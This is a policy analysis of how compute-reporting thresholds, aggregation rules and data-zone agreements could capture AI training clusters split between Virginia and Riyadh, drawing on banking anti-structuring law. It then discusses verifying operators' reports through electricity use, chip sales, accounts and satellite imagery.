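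Splitting a run across sites can reduce efficiency in two ways, but only one affects the operation count. If chips wait for data, the run takes longer but uses the same number of operations. If the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, the developer may need more operations to reach the same quality. Epoch AI, citing earlier research on DiLoCo, puts the loss from using eight sites instead of one at a factor of 1.5. A developer that needed 8 × 10^25 operations at one site would then need 1.2 × 10^26 at eight, and would cross the run threshold because it had split the work. Google's newer results suggest a smaller penalty, so a regulator shouldn't rely on splitting to push a run over the threshold.

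Large laboratories already train across sites, though they publish few details. Kryś and colleagues list GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, but the distances between the data centres are unknown. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, so that they can work on a single training job. Epoch AI's estimate for the Atlanta site implies a theoretical peak of about 10^21 OP/s, ten times the cluster threshold, so splitting would not have kept a site of that size out of the reports.

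It is safe to assume that a well-funded company could train one model at two sites in the same part of the world with little loss of speed. A joint run between Virginia and Riyadh is plausible, but nobody has published one close to this size. The longer delay is probably a smaller obstacle than the cost of enough bandwidth, and methods like Google's reduce the bandwidth needed. A rule written in 2026 should treat such a run as possible, since the rule may have to last for years.

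Training over ordinary internet connections is further behind. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest such runs used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest conventional ones. Their computation had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for conventional runs. At those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks can gather enough chips to do so this decade.

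### Why companies divide their capacity

Companies usually divide capacity among sites because of electricity constraints. Microsoft attributes the distance between its first and second sites to the availability of land and power. Li and colleagues write that limits on the grid are pushing Meta's training into several regions. According to Epoch AI, American requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid can take over 55 months, and utilities are wary of investing in power lines for a single huge customer that might go bankrupt. Several smaller sites can use spare capacity at existing power stations, and a company can add more sites later.

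Companies also divide capacity to use chips they already have. Google's method can combine different generations of chips and use machines at distant sites whenever they are idle. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues simulated a run that always had four groups of chips and as many as 16 when spare capacity was available. With the largest additions, the run finished in 62 per cent of the original time. If the Riyadh hall joined a Virginia run only at night, the number of chips and each country's share of the work would vary, so a report filed in advance could only estimate them.

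Local opposition to data centres is another motive for splitting capacity between the United States and the Gulf. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, a September 2026 analysis, cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and another survey in which local opposition rose from 49 to 61 per cent in four months. American companies are considering building abroad as a result, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want to attract them. Export licences could also lead to a split, because a company that can use 60,000 chips but has permission to send only 35,000 to Riyadh has to put the rest somewhere else.

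Splitting capacity between sites also has drawbacks. Epoch AI notes that links between sites can fail, the software becomes more complicated, and each location has its own permit requirements and shortage of skilled workers. It expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt where they can, and to spread out mainly for projects of more than ten gigawatts.

By that standard, the example is an odd cluster to divide. All 60,000 H100s draw about 76 megawatts before cooling, and the same capacity in Rubin chips would need only about 17 megawatts. Either amount is much easier to find at one site than a gigawatt. If a company said it had split the cluster for lack of power, an official could reasonably ask which sites it had tried. But the company might have a better reason, such as customers in both countries or chips left over from an older project.

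### Splitting to avoid a report

No documented case of multi-site training appears to have been an attempt to avoid reporting. The companies involved have mostly publicised it, and their stated reasons are technical or commercial. Kryś and colleagues give no real example of compute structuring and are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

This is weak evidence about how companies would behave under a real rule. The American cluster threshold never became a standing reporting duty, so companies have had almost nothing to avoid. A company that had divided a cluster to stay under 10^20 OP/s would also have had little reason to announce it.

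Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports concern that governments could in the future lose track of who has enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Rahman concludes from a simulation that developers could exceed every existing training threshold on hardware too dispersed for any proposed cluster rule to cover, though the cost would be unattractive today. That cost should be much lower for a company that already has two large sites and only needs to keep each below 10^20 OP/s.

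*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the practice to financial structuring, in which someone divides a large payment into smaller ones so that a bank won't report it to the authorities. American law makes it an offence to divide cash deposits for that purpose. The 2024 proposal had no equivalent, so a company could have split its cluster purely to avoid reporting and still complied with the cluster rule. BIS would have known as little about that cluster as about one split for lack of electricity.

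## Writing thresholds and zone agreements that count divided capacity

American banks have long faced a similar problem with cash. They must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so a customer who wants to avoid a report may split the cash into smaller amounts. Federal law has an aggregation rule, which requires banks to add such amounts together, and it bans splitting them to avoid a report. The 2024 American proposal on AI had neither provision, so a Delaware company could keep 30,000 H100 chips in Virginia and 30,000 in a Riyadh hub and report no cluster. Together the chips have 1.19 × 10^20 OP/s, but each half falls below the threshold of 10^20 OP/s.

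### How banks add up cash

The current federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. A customer who deposits $6,000 at one branch and $5,000 at another on the same day has therefore made a reportable deposit of $11,000.

The duty depends on what the bank knows. In one case the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, FinCEN, considered two agents of the same company who had each handled part of a customer's cash, neither aware of the other. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation* concludes that the company had to report, because it knew of both transactions. In the divided cluster, the Delaware company is in that position. The managers of each hall might know only their own chips, but head office knows about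 all 60,000. (The 2024 proposal in the Federal Register even defined "knowledge", by reference to export law, although none of its duties used the word.)

Two features of the bank rules would cause trouble in a compute rule. A bank counts only its domestic branches, so the equivalent rule for chips would leave out the Riyadh hall. Banks also presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if one person owns them all. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) lists facts that can rebut this presumption, such as shared staff, a shared address or one business repeatedly paying another's bills. A Saudi subsidiary with its own engineers, building and accounts would count as independent, even though its parent could order it to join a training run.

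### Capacity under common control

The most direct repair is to make a company add up everything it controls, anywhere in the world. A clause could read:

> A company must report if it and the companies it controls hold chips with a combined theoretical peak of more than 10^20 OP/s, wherever the chips are. It must list each site of 10^18 OP/s or more. A company controls another if it owns more than half of that company or can decide how that company uses its chips.

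The Delaware company would then report all 60,000 chips, whether its branch or a Saudi subsidiary held the Riyadh half. The clause should apply to the highest combined capacity on any day in the quarter, so that a company can't avoid reporting by having chips in transit on the reporting date. A site of 10^18 OP/s has about 505 H100s, so a company would need about 120 sites to hold 60,000 H100s while keeping each site below that floor.

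Two unrelated companies that pool 30,000 chips each would still not have to report. A French company that rents 30,000 chips from each of two providers would not have to report either, unless renting gives it control. The rule is also hard to apply when the parent company is foreign, because an American subsidiary must comply but may not know what its sister companies own and cannot make them disclose it.

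Officials would sometimes struggle to find out who controls whom. A recent review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that the Treasury had not taken steps to fill the gaps in ownership data left by a 2025 exemption for domestic companies. Such gaps are a bigger problem for tracking cash than for tracking chips, since almost anyone can set up a shell company and open an account. Few buyers can pay for 30,000 H100s, and their suppliers generally know who they are.

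The burden on companies should be modest, because a company adding up its own chips needs only its own asset records. The Software & Information Industry Association's *AI Export Control IFR Coalition Letter* (2024) called it "costly and impractical" to add up chip sales worldwide, but that objection was to national caps on chips, which would have required exporters to count their competitors' sales as well.

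The United States could enforce this rule through the parent in Delaware. Saudi Arabia could require the branch to state the group's total but would have no way to check the Virginia half.

### Linked sites

A rule could instead treat linked sites as one cluster, whoever owns them. The 2024 proposal partly did this by dropping the single-building condition, but its limit of 300 Gbit/s leaves the two halves separate. Lowering the limit would not help much. Google's method needed only 0.84 Gbit/s in simulation, and a limit that low would count almost any two data centres with a decent internet connection as one cluster.

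A test based on how sites are used would work better than one based on speed. Sites would count as one cluster if their operators use them for the same training job, or have set them up to make that possible. The November 2026 chip rule already does something like this when it adds up customers' access across "linked data centers".

This approach is better than the ownership test when two unrelated companies cooperate, because the American company would have to report the whole cluster. It is worse at finding capacity that nobody has linked yet. It is also harder to apply, because people could disagree about what "set up so that they can" covers. Many companies run the same software at all their sites, and an engineer might need anywhere from a day to a year to make two of them train together. Each state can inspect only its own end of the link, so neither could enforce the test well without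 the other's help.

### A list of sites for each run

A developer that has to report a training run could also be required to list every site it used, with the operator, the dates, the type and number of chips, and the number of operations performed there. In a comment for the Future of Life Institute, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) recommended that developers report the hardware they used. A list of sites would require only a little more information. For a joint run of 10^26 operations, the Delaware company would list about 5 × 10^25 in Virginia and 5 × 10^25 in Riyadh.

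The list would cover rented chips, which a rule based on ownership handles badly. It would also cover pre-training at one site and reinforcement learning at another, if the run threshold adds the stages together, as California's does. But it would reveal nothing about a company that stops each run at 9 × 10^25 operations or uses its chips only to answer customers' questions.

The developer is also the easiest party to get reports from. When the Commerce Department proposed separate rules for cloud providers, SIIA (2024) objected that the Stored Communications Act, a privacy law, bars providers from giving the government a customer's name, address or payment details without legal process. That objection doesn't apply to a developer reporting its own run, because it discloses nobody else's records. The state with authority over the developer can enforce the reporting duty wherever the machines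 are.

### Lower thresholds and chip counts

Halving the cluster threshold to 5 × 10^19 OP/s would make each half of the divided cluster reportable. The company could then use three sites of 20,000 chips, with 4 × 10^19 OP/s each. With a threshold of 10^19 OP/s, it would need 12 sites to avoid reporting, which is much less convenient. However, that threshold would also apply to any operator with 572 of NVIDIA's 2026 Rubin chips, or eight racks.

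The advantage of a low threshold is that a host state can apply it to the machines on its own territory. Saudi Arabia could do so without knowing anything about the machines in Virginia. By contrast, the ownership and site-list rules depend on reaching the parent or the developer, who may be abroad.

MIRI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, recommended lowering the thresholds over time because better algorithms need less computation (MIRI 2024). It estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months. If that rate has held since September 2024, a developer could now match the performance of a 10^26 run from that time with roughly 10^25 operations. Some of MIRI's researchers later proposed a much lower threshold in a draft international agreement of November 2025, which would put clusters of more than 16 H100s under government monitoring. That is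 about 1/3,000 of the old American threshold. Such a low threshold suits a treaty meant to stop dangerous training, which has to account for nearly every chip, but would be excessive for a scheme meant to tell officials who has the largest clusters.

Bank reporting shows what happens when a threshold is too low for its purpose. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for currency transaction reports in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, which would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), banks and other institutions filed about 167 million reports in ten years, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 per cent of them through FinCEN's portal. The adjusted threshold would have cut filings by at least 90 per cent a year.

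These figures may make the reports look less useful than they are. The IRS found cash reports linked to the main subject in nearly 67 per cent of its criminal investigations in fiscal 2025. But a link doesn't mean the report helped, and only 11.7 per cent of the investigations began with a bank filing of any kind. A compute rule would produce far fewer than 167 million reports, so a small office could probably read them all. The political difficulty may be greater. FinCEN has withdrawn a six-year-old plan to lower a different threshold, for records of cross-border transfers, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

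Another approach is to count the chips a company holds at each site instead of its clusters. Chaudhry proposed a registry of large groups of advanced chips, down to the individual chip. Chip-makers would report large sales, and companies with large clusters would report resales. But the registry would cover only the United States and would keep the 2023 order's definition of a cluster, which is limited to a single data centre, so it would include neither half of the example. A separate part of the proposal would include the Virginia half, because it would have American data centres report the type and number of their chips and mentions no minimum size.

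A chip count that lists chips by type avoids any argument about links or numerical precision. Most companies could produce one from their asset records, though tracking chips through several resales would be much more work. Each state could enforce a count at its own sites, but someone would still have to add up the counts from all the sites.

### Forbidding division to avoid a report

Congress banned structuring, or dividing cash to avoid a report, in 1986, after several appeals courts had found that it was not a crime. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bars anyone from structuring a transaction, or helping someone else to, "for the purpose of evading" the reports. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in serious cases.

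In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court exposed a drafting mistake. The general penalty clause required a "willful" violation, and the Court held that prosecutors therefore had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, according to *2033. Structuring*, an archived page of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors. Congress removed the requirement in September 1994, and prosecutors now need to prove only that the defendant acted to evade a report. A compute rule should use the later wording, because an engineer who keeps a cluster just under 10^20 OP/s may well not know this is banned.

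If the Delaware company's emails showed that it moved 9,500 chips to Riyadh to bring Virginia below the threshold, it would have broken the law under such a ban. If it had moved them because the local utility refused it more power, the move would have been legal, and the government would still know nothing about the cluster. Because companies mostly divide capacity for lack of electricity, a ban alone would produce very few reports.

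A ban is more useful alongside an aggregation rule. Once a company must add up its own sites, it can avoid a report only by more contrived means that are harder to explain innocently, such as putting chips in a friendly company's name or keeping every site below the floor. The ban places almost no burden on honest companies, but investigators need access to internal messages to prove a purpose, so in practice only a state with authority over the company could enforce it. The clause would have to mention foreign sites expressly, because the main ban in banking law covers only dealings with domestic institutions.

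The table shows when the US government would learn about all 60,000 chips under each rule, assuming the rules otherwise bind the same people as the 2024 proposal.

| Rule | Riyadh half with the branch | With a Saudi subsidiary | With an unrelated Saudi company | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common control worldwide | Yes | Yes, from the parent | No | The parent's state |
| Linked sites, judged by use | If they can share work | If they can share work | If they can share work | Both states together |
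| List of sites for each run | For a run over 10^26 | If the parent conducts the run | If an American developer conducts it | The developer's state |
| Threshold of 5 × 10^19 OP/s | Yes, as two clusters | Virginia half only | Virginia half only | Each state, on its territory |
| Chips held at each site | Yes | Virginia half only | Virginia half only | Each state, on its territory |
| Ban on splitting | No report, but a penalty if purpose is proved | The same | The same | The company's state |

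A guest state is best served by combining the common-control rule, which covers capacity that a company owns but may not be using, with the list of sites, which covers capacity that it rents. A host state would do better with a fairly low threshold for machines on its territory. The main reason to address divided clusters in the zone agreement is that neither state alone can see all of every such cluster.

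### What companies objected to in 2024

The comments on the 2024 proposal suggest how companies would receive such rules. BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year averages about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) calls 333 hours the maximum that BIS expected, but it is a minimum, since each company's share rises if there are fewer than 15. The Chamber's broader complaint, that BIS had underestimated the work, is more persuasive, because a report would need people from infrastructure, modelling, testing, sales forecasting and legal teams.

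But most of that work concerns models. A company doesn't need its testing staff to report where its chips are and how many it has. An aggregation rule for clusters could therefore be much cheaper than the whole 2024 scheme.

The Chamber wanted annual reports. In its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), CCIA, a trade group for computer and internet companies, would have accepted reports every six months and asked for 60 days to answer questions. It also suggested that a company describe a cluster in detail once and then just confirm that it was still running. This is sensible, and it would settle whether a company had to keep reporting the same machines, which the proposal left unclear.

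The groups were also worried about leaks. SIIA (2024) objected to sending reports by email, even with encrypted attachments, because someone who broke into an inbox might find the password there too. It wanted BIS to collect less and to keep it in an isolated system. All three groups asked BIS about protection from freedom-of-information requests. BIS could have done most of what the groups wanted without learning less about clusters.

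Omaar (2024) raised a different objection in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, arguing that computation thresholds may miss capable models and burden open-source projects. This is a fair criticism of run thresholds but a weaker one of a cluster rule, since few open-source projects own 50,000 H100s.

MIRI wanted BIS to ask for more information about each cluster, including its chips, the links between them, power use, planned upgrades and recent sales of hardware. It also wanted operators to identify customers who bought significant computing power but stayed below the reporting threshold, since they might be dividing a run. That would help with the French company that rents from two providers, but only if both providers report to the same government or their governments share information. Identifying these customers would also raise SIIA's privacy objection.

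### What the digital-embassy papers recommend

Governments that negotiate zones have had little prompting to think about this. The World Economic Forum's framework of May 2026 comes closest to recommending capacity reports where it proposes independent oversight, perhaps by a joint commission of the two states, with regular reviews of telemetry (automatic data from the systems), audit results and "material changes". The two governments could define a material change to include a large increase in chips. But the Forum proposes the commission in a passage about protecting data, and a commission set up on those terms would probably look at who had opened which files.

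The Tony Blair Institute's paper contains no capacity report either. It recommends that agreements define "activation thresholds", but these determine when a backup government service should start running abroad and are unrelated to computing power. The paper accepts that a host needs some oversight of infrastructure, providers and compliance to meet its own legal and security obligations. It combines this oversight with a promise of non-interference and leaves each pair of states to reconcile the two. A capacity report is a fairly easy place to start, since it shows the host how large the installation is without revealing what anyone is computing.

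### Clauses for a zone agreement

The company that holds the chips should report, whatever its nationality. An agreement between states does not normally bind a company directly, so the host should also write the duty into its own law or make it a condition of the operator's approval. In a Saudi extended hub, the duty would fit naturally in the operator's separate agreement with the Saudi authority. In a private hub, the guest government would report for itself. This clause would close the gap left by the 2024 definition of a covered U.S. person, because Saudi Arabia has authority over a Saudi subsidiary and could pass the subsidiary's report to Washington.

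The operator's report should list the number and exact model of its chips, the speed of its links to other sites, and any group of sites it belongs to. Each government can then apply its own measure. For example, the 30,000 H100s in the Riyadh half come to 5.9 × 10^19 OP/s at 8 bits, or about 475 million TPP under the chip controls. If the agreement named only one unit, the two sides would have to renegotiate whenever either changed its rules. Any threshold should be in an annex that a joint commission can amend.

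Annual reports are too infrequent because the 60,000 chips could complete seven runs of 10^26 operations between reports. A full report every quarter would waste time when the machines haven't changed, so the operator could send one full inventory, then a one-line confirmation each quarter, and a prompt notice if capacity changes by more than, say, a tenth. MIRI suggested one business week for unplanned training runs, and the same deadline would work for this notice.

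The operator should send the report to both the guest and host governments itself. If it reported only to BIS, American law would generally stop BIS from passing the figures to Saudi Arabia, but nothing in the proposal would have stopped a company from disclosing its own figures. The guest state should receive the full inventory. The host could manage with less, perhaps the location, the power demand, a capacity band such as "between 5 × 10^19 and 10^20 OP/s", and whether the site belongs to a group above the threshold. It doesn't need the address of the hall in Virginia. When the guest is a third country such as France, the agreement should also let the operator give its figures to the United States as supplier of the chips.

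MIRI proposed three levels of secrecy, with training methods and the location of model weights at the top and harmless general information at the bottom. Capacity figures probably belong in the middle, where designated agencies can share them but the public can't see them. The agreement should name those agencies on both sides, require reports to go through a secure portal instead of email, and exempt them from freedom-of-information requests.

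A zone agreement should state that immunity for premises, data or communications does not excuse anyone from reporting capacity, and that reporting does not waive immunity or give host officials a right to enter the premises. For a virtual hub, the agreement should add that chip counts are not customer content, so that a provider cannot claim that only the customer's home state may ask for them.

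**A shared identifier.** Suppose that the Delaware company reports 60,000 chips to BIS, and that BIS also receives a report on the 30,000 in Riyadh under the zone agreement. An official who adds the two gets 90,000. To prevent this, each site needs a permanent number, and sites under common control or in joint use need a group number as well:

| Report | Site | Group | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company to BIS | V-1 | G-7 | 30,000 |
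| Company to BIS | R-1 | G-7 | 30,000 |
| Riyadh operator to both governments | R-1 | G-7 | 30,000 |

The official counts R-1 once and gets 60,000 for G-7. If the Riyadh report arrives with a group number but BIS has no report on V-1, the official knows something is missing. FinCEN has banks do something similar on a small scale. When two businesses turn out not to be independent, the bank files one report with a single total and a separate section for each business.

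The site number should stay with the site when the chips change hands, or a sale would look like one cluster closing and another opening. If chips move from Virginia to Riyadh, both sites should report the same transfer date. A hall that straddles the zone's boundary needs two site numbers and one group number. The Saudi register of hubs could hold the numbers for Saudi sites, but data centres outside the hubs and sites in Virginia would need numbers too. A numbering scheme would therefore work best if several governments ran it together.

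The reporting duty should continue even if either state repeals its own reporting rule, and it should last through any transition period after the zone closes. Otherwise a change of president could end it, as happened to the American reporting scheme in January 2025.

### The case against reporting to two governments

A company may choose a zone so that it deals with one government instead of two. If it has to report its machines to both Saudi Arabia and the United States, it loses part of that benefit and may go to another host that asks for less. SIIA made a milder version of this point when it urged BIS to align its reporting requirements with foreign rules so that companies would not have to do the same work twice.

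The risk of misuse is more serious than the paperwork. A foreign operator would be giving details of its growth to the government that owns Humain, a competitor. The Tony Blair Institute warns that a host could use compliance checks as leverage in a trade dispute, and a reporting duty gives officials one more thing to check. The World Economic Forum says a surge in the host's own demand could restrict a guest's access, and a host that knows exactly how many chips a hub contains could more easily claim some of them.

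These are good reasons to limit what the host receives, but they don't justify giving it nothing. A capacity band is of little use to a competitor, and Saudi Arabia would learn roughly as much from the electricity it supplies. The draft hub law also preserves Saudi Arabia's right to act against harmful use of virtual hubs. Officials can hardly use that right sensibly if they don't know which hubs are large enough to train a powerful model. Reporting to both governments adds little work if they accept the same form.

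The reply is weaker for a private hub that does secret government work. A guest might refuse to disclose even a capacity band, and the host would have to decide whether it wanted the hub enough to agree. The guest government could still publish a rough capacity figure at home, which would fit the Tony Blair Institute's recommendation that citizens know what their state hosts abroad and which law applies.

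Competition between hosts is probably the hardest problem. If Saudi Arabia requires reports and Abu Dhabi offers a waiver, some operators will prefer Abu Dhabi. The United States could remove most of that advantage, because advanced American chips need an export licence for either country and BIS could attach the same reporting condition to every licence. It could not impose that condition on a host outside the licensing lists, or on an operator that buys its chips from Huawei.

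## Checking a report against outside evidence

An operator in a data zone could have 60,000 H100 chips and report only 20,000. Saudi officials might have no right to enter the zone and count the chips, and American officials would need Saudi permission to inspect anything in the Kingdom. Both governments can still compare the report with evidence from outside the zone, though each has only part of that evidence.

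| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connections and electricity use | Host state, through its utilities | The most chips that could be running | Chip type and purpose |
| Export licences and chip sales | Supplier state | How many chips of each type a buyer received | Later moves |
| Company accounts and run records | Guest state, if the company comes under its law | Spending on hardware; the size of a run | Often the site |
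| Satellite and thermal images | Anyone who can get them | Size, cooling and start date | Owner, user and governing law |

### Electricity

At roughly 1.4 kW per chip, servers included, the 60,000 H100s need

60,000 × 1.4 kW = 84 MW

before cooling. The per-chip figure holds up reasonably well. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), use an NVIDIA data sheet to put 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each. That covers the servers, which would need 76 to 78 MW in this example, depending on rounding. Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for the rest of the computing equipment, which brings the total to about 89 MW. So 84 MW is a fair middle figure.

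To account for cooling and other losses, Epoch AI multiplies the computing equipment's power draw by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, so the grid connection should be able to supply between 101 and 118 MW. The higher figure is more likely near Riyadh, because cooling needs peak on hot days.

A Saudi utility could hardly overlook a load like that. *Saudi Arabia's data center race* (Diaaeddine, 2026) puts the total capacity of the Kingdom's data centres at around 440 MW in 2025, and this cluster alone would equal nearly a fifth of that. Running at full power for a year, it would use about a third of the electricity that Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues estimate all Saudi data centres together used in 2024. The host may also hear of a project long before it opens. Humain, for example, negotiated its electricity supply with the energy minister and the power companies,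 according to Semafor.

As with the EU's energy reports, power in megawatts is a poor measure of computing capacity. At 2.5 kW each, including cooling, 60,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips would need 150 MW, but each does the work of nearly nine H100s at 8 bits. A 100 MW connection that could barely supply the H100 cluster could therefore supply Rubin chips with six times the cluster's computing capacity.

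Huawei's 2026 chips are at the other extreme. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a site in Inner Mongolia, projects that one new building will add 135 MW and about 37,000 H100-equivalents, using roughly 76,000 Ascend 950DT chips. That is 1.8 kW for a chip with about half the speed of H100. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* give two intermediate cases. At each of these ratios, 84 MW before cooling would support very different clusters:

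| Hardware | Power and capacity behind the ratio | H100-equivalents on 84 MW | OP/s at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 135 MW for 37,000 | 23,000 | 4.6 × 10^19 |
| H100 | 84 MW for 60,000 | 60,000 | 1.19 × 10^20 |
| Google's mixed chips in Omaha | 237 MW for 199,000 | 71,000 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Projected first phase of Stargate UAE | 200 MW for 253,000 | 106,000 | 2.1 × 10^20 |
| Rubin | 2.5 kW per chip, with cooling | At least 297,000 | At least 5.9 × 10^20 |

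The cluster threshold of 10^20 OP/s falls between the first two rows, so an official needs to know the chip model as well as the megawatts to tell whether the operator has to report. The conversion also goes out of date quickly, since Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year.

A high power reading is more informative than a low one. If the computing equipment draws 84 MW, the operator cannot be running only 20,000 H100s, which need about 28 MW. But a draw of 28 MW doesn't rule out 60,000 chips, because most of them could be idle. Grid records also leave out power that the operator generates on site.

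### Can a power meter detect training?

A monthly electricity bill can't distinguish training from inference, because a busy cluster uses a great deal of electricity for either. A meter that takes much more frequent readings might show the difference. In an ordinary large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a fairly regular rhythm, while chips running inference have no such shared rhythm.

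Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre whose operator had declared that it was running inference. With at least two power readings a second, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, and raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases. They also simulated operators who tried to disguise the rhythm of power use during training. With a full day of data, the method detected at least 87 per cent of runs under the most effective disguise they found, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small training experiments, that disguise required roughly two to four times the computation to reach the same result.

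The results are promising, but the power data came from a model rather than a working data centre. The method detects a regular rhythm, so other machines with a similar cycle could trigger it. It also can't measure the size of a run in FLOP.

An electricity meter suits a data zone because it could be on the supply cable, on the host's side of the boundary. A guest state might reasonably object that frequent readings would let the host monitor what the guest's companies do, which a monthly total would not. The zone agreement should therefore specify how often the host may read the meter.

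### Chip sales

Sales records can identify the chip model, which the power check cannot. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the rest, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these but would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

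That is a good result for public research, and BIS should do better for the sales it licenses. But knowing who bought the chips doesn't establish where they are now. If a company receives 30,000 chips in Riyadh and later sends 10,000 to Jeddah, the original sales record stays the same. The buyer might also have sold some or still have some in a warehouse.

Comparing chip sales with power capacity narrows the possible uses of a site. Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips in new Saudi Arabia AI* (2025) reported that Humain was building up to 100 MW of initial capacity and had local approval to buy 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. If these were GB300s at about 2 kW each, the ratio implied by the Stargate UAE projection, they would need 36 MW before cooling. An official could fairly have asked what the remaining capacity was for. The later American approval suggests it was for more chips,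 since 35,000 GB300s would need about 70 MW, or 98 MW with Epoch AI's higher allowance for cooling.

### Accounts and run records

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At that rate, the owner of the 60,000 H100s should have spent about $2.2 billion on hardware, while an owner of 20,000 would have spent about $730 million. If the guest state's officials can see the company's accounts, they should notice a difference of that size.

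However, group accounts often combine many sites, and a company that leases its chips may record them differently. Accounts are also a poor substitute for chip records. Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat, so $2.2 billion could have bought H100s or a much faster cluster of newer chips.

The developer's own records are the best evidence about a training run, and officials can check its chip logs against the host's electricity figures. At full rated power, the 60,000 H100s would use about 99 GWh before cooling in the 49 days they need for 10^26 operations. If the site used only 30 GWh in that time, it can't have performed the run on H100s at that efficiency. Usage of 99 GWh would show that the run was possible, but the site might have used the chips to answer customers' questions instead.

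### Satellite and thermal images

AI chips give off so much heat that most large AI data centres have rows of fans outside or on the roof. To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling equipment, counts the units and measures their fans. It then uses a model based on hundreds of commercial products to estimate the cooling capacity, and from that the power of the computing equipment.

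At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow in the building's permit converts to about 212 MW. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. This range may make Epoch AI's model look slightly more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same data.

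Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value in 80 per cent of cases, so an estimate for the example would usually fall between 60 and 118 MW, or 43,000 to 84,000 H100s. The threshold of about 50,500 H100s is within that range, so an image could not establish whether the operator should have reported. It could still give strong grounds for doubting a report of 20,000 H100s.

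Larger errors happen when the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips. It helps to have several sources. Epoch AI had six for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

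Images are also useful for checking dates. Epoch AI used parked cars, coloured streaks around turning fans and, in one case, water vapour above the cooling towers to judge that buildings at Horinger were operating. An official could use such signs to test a claim that a cluster had not yet started. Thermal images help too, but Epoch AI takes its own from drones, which a host state can refuse to allow.

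Small sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one test in which a satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100s. With Rubin chips, 10 MW could support about 35,000 H100-equivalents, or 70 per cent of the cluster threshold, so a Rubin cluster at the threshold would be only just large enough for the classifier to find. The test was small, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

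Even a perfect image doesn't show who owns the chips or which company uses them. Epoch AI lists G42 only as the "likely" owner of the chips at Stargate UAE.

### Access to images of the Gulf

Satellite images of the Gulf are less freely available than those of most places. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the American satellite company Planet Labs delayed new images of the Gulf states by four days and then by 14, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In April the delay became indefinite. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold pictures of the conflict region. Planet restored its Middle East images in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported on 30 November that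 the company was restricting the images at Washington's request.

Free European images remain an alternative. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, describes how journalists used them to check pictures of war damage. The European Union now delays images of some areas by 24 hours (InternetUA, 2026), but that doesn't matter for monitoring construction. Resolution is a bigger problem, because the free images can show cleared land and new roofs, but counting fans requires commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres.

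The latest high-resolution image in Epoch AI's profile of Stargate UAE dates from November 2025. The profile's projection that the first 200 MW would be operating by 1 December 2026 relies partly on the progress of a similar building in another emirate. A government that plans to check a Gulf zone with images should arrange its own supply of them, because the United States can influence what American companies sell.

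### Several zones in one building

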